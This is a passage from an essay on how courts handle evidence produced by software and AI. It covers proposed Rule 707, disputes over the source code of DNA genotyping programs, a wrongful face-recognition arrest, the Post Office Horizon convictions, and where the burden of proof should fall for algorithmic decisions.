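The law professor Jeffrey Bellin takes a position between the two. In an abstract quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Bellin argues that existing rules mostly suffice but leave a gap for non-expert witnesses. No rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin looks to hearsay law for the solution, although the committee thought hearsay law probably did not apply.

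Some commenters who agreed that courts need a rule said that an expert should always have to establish reliability. Others thought that unbiased validation tests could do so without an expert. Version Two allows for this, as its note mentions "convincing validation tests" and objective studies that show a low error rate. According to the note, judges should usually exclude output that nobody can explain, but an expert may overcome this problem by describing the system's training and presenting validation studies.

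Validation studies seem to be a good way to show that a method works in general, but they are less likely to be enough by themselves in a particular case. The jury might hear only the fraud screen's overall false positive rate and not the much higher rate for people like the defendant. An expert who knew the study could point out the higher rate to the judge, perhaps in a written statement, which would cost less than testifying in person. The law professor Andrea Roth told the committee that courts already accept such statements in *Daubert* hearings.

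The committee decided to hear from technical experts and trial lawyers before going further. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it met in Boston on 15 October 2026 and began with a panel on deepfakes, which raise the separate problem of whether evidence is genuine. The official account of what the committee decided about Rule 707 may not appear until early 2027, since it covered its previous autumn meeting in a report prepared for a meeting the following January (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Report to the Standing Committee*, 2025).

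The rule is at best several years away. It is not among the proposals in the Judicial Conference's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), which opened in August. If the judiciary publishes a new draft in summer 2027, the rule would take effect in December 2029 on the usual timetable. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules.

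### DNA software and its source code

Courts have more experience with probabilistic genotyping software, which calculates likelihood ratios from mixed DNA samples. Experts usually present its results, so judges have had to decide what the experts must prove and what the defence may see.

Two DNA analysis programs can disagree about the same sample. In New York in 2016, prosecutors accused Oral Hillary of murdering a 12-year-old boy. TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result on a sample from the case, while STRmix linked it to Hillary. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local police laboratory had not validated the program for its own use, and studies from elsewhere were not enough. Hillary was acquitted.

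Access to source code was also disputed in *State v. Pickett* (2021). New Jersey prosecutors charged Corey Pickett over a fatal shooting and relied on TrueAllele, a program that had analysed DNA from a gun and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for its source code. Cybergenetics, the developer, pointed to more than 30 validation studies, but its own scientists had helped to write most of the published ones. Its founder, Mark Perlin, said that the code ran to 170,000 lines and would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. The company offered to let an expert inspect the code under supervision and take handwritten notes, with a liability of $1 million if any secrets leaked.

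The appeal court ruled that the defence was entitled to TrueAllele's code and related development records, under an order protecting the company's secrets. It held that a judge could not properly assess a new program's reliability if only the developer and the prosecution could examine how it worked. The court did not find TrueAllele unreliable.

Earlier cases supported the court's concern. In 2016, a federal judge let a defence expert examine the code of a DNA program that New York City's laboratory had written. The expert found that the program sometimes left data out of its calculations, a step that the published validation had not described. In Australia, a coding error in STRmix affected the figures in 60 cases.

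Other courts have sided with the developers. A California appeal court refused to order disclosure of TrueAllele's code in 2015, and New York's highest court accepted the program in 2022 without requiring disclosure. One argument for this view is that tests on samples of known origin show how the program performs, whatever its code looks like. But tests can miss a fault that affects only rare samples, and someone reading the program's 170,000 lines of code could also overlook a fault. The defence would also benefit from running the program on samples it chooses.

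In June 2021, four months after *Pickett*, NIST published a draft review of the science behind DNA mixture interpretation. The review concluded that outsiders had too little public data to judge the reliability of the methods, including the software. Many laboratories had run tests but published only summaries. Releasing the result for each test sample, unlike releasing source code, would help defendants find tests similar to their own case.

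### An arrest after an untested match

Much evidence from software never reaches a trial. In October 2018, a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Police sent a blurry image from the shop's security camera for a face recognition search, which returned 243 possible matches ranked by similarity. Robert Williams's old driving licence photograph was ninth.

A detective put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams. Police arrested him outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

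The line-up seemed to confirm the match but added little independent evidence. The software had picked Williams out of millions of people because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then looked for the person who most resembled the man in the same video. If a chance resemblance had caused the software to pick the wrong person, it was likely to mislead her too.

Rule 707 would not have prevented this arrest, because it concerns trials in federal court, and US evidence rules generally do not apply when a judge issues an arrest warrant. Williams sued, and in 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its procedures. Its police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, or put a person in a line-up on that basis without other evidence linking them to the crime.

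Defendants who reach court may be able to find out more about a match. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New Jersey's appeal court applied the reasoning of *Pickett* to face recognition and ordered prosecutors to disclose information about the software used to identify a robbery suspect, including its error rates. The defence would also need to know the quality of the test images.

### The Post Office and the presumption of reliability

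English law once required anyone who offered computer evidence in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, argued in 1997 that this was impractical, and Parliament abolished the requirement in 1999. The courts went back to an older presumption that machines work properly, so the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable only if the defence first produces some evidence of a fault.

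During the same period, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon began to show unexplained shortfalls in the accounts of subpostmasters, who ran local branches. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, about 700 of them in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself.

The Post Office accused Seema Misra, a subpostmaster, of stealing about £74,000. To raise a doubt about Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, her defence needed evidence that only the Post Office and Fujitsu held. It asked for records that might have revealed faults in the system but did not get the disclosure it needed. A jury convicted her in 2010, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

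In 2019, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had repeatedly caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Misra and 38 others in 2021. The court found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and had in effect tried to make defendants prove that no money was missing. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

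The failure to disclose known faults was also a cause, since disclosure would have given the defence the evidence it needed. But the presumption made it easier for the Post Office to avoid the question. It also lets a machine's general reliability stand in for evidence about what happened in a particular case. Suppose an accounting system produces 120,000 monthly accounts a year. A software fault creates a false shortfall in 120 of them, and theft creates a real shortfall in another 120. The system is free of such faults in 99.9% of accounts, yet half of the 240 shortfalls are false.

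In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption that computers work correctly. It wanted to avoid burdening trials with disputes about routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings. The consultation closed that April and did not itself change the law.

A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Bev Littlewood, had already proposed a compromise. The side relying on a computer would first disclose documents that a well-run organisation should have, such as its list of known faults, its record of changes and its security audits. If the documents gave no reason for doubt, the court could presume that the computer was reliable. If they raised doubts, or that side could not produce them, it would have to prove that faults had not affected the evidence.

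### Who should have to prove what?

In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt, and Horizon shows how presuming that software works correctly can weaken that rule. In a civil case, the person who sues normally has to prove the claim. This rule works badly if the other side chose the system, ran it and kept all the records. The refused applicant cannot prove that Version 3 misjudged her if she has never seen its test results.

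European law already shifts the burden of proof in some situations. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid its staff under a system that nobody outside management could understand. The European Court of Justice ruled that the employer had to prove its system did not discriminate if a woman showed that, across a fairly large number of employees, women earned less than men on average. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, requires courts to presume a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence it was ordered to produce. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a refused loan.

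The main objection to shifting the burden of proof is cost. If anyone could make a lender prove from scratch that its model works, the lender might face thousands of identical disputes, and borrowers would pay for them. Some challenges would be hopeless. The two-step approach proposed for computer evidence in England deals with much of this objection, because the lender can prepare one test report for each version of the model and produce the other records automatically.

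If the refused applicant challenged the decision, the lender would first have to produce the six records and show that the March inputs, run through Version 3, give 14%. If it could do that, and its tests covered people like her, she would have to point to something specific, such as the repaid car loan or the low default rate among people in new jobs. The lender, which has the data she lacks, would then have to prove that the refusal was still justified.

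The rule also needs a consequence for missing records, or an organisation could protect itself by keeping as little as possible. A US federal judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them. A lender that routinely deleted its logs after six months, before it had reason to expect a lawsuit, would avoid that assumption. A better rule for high-stakes decisions would hold any doubt about a deleted record's contents against the lender if it deleted the record before the deadline for challenging the decision.
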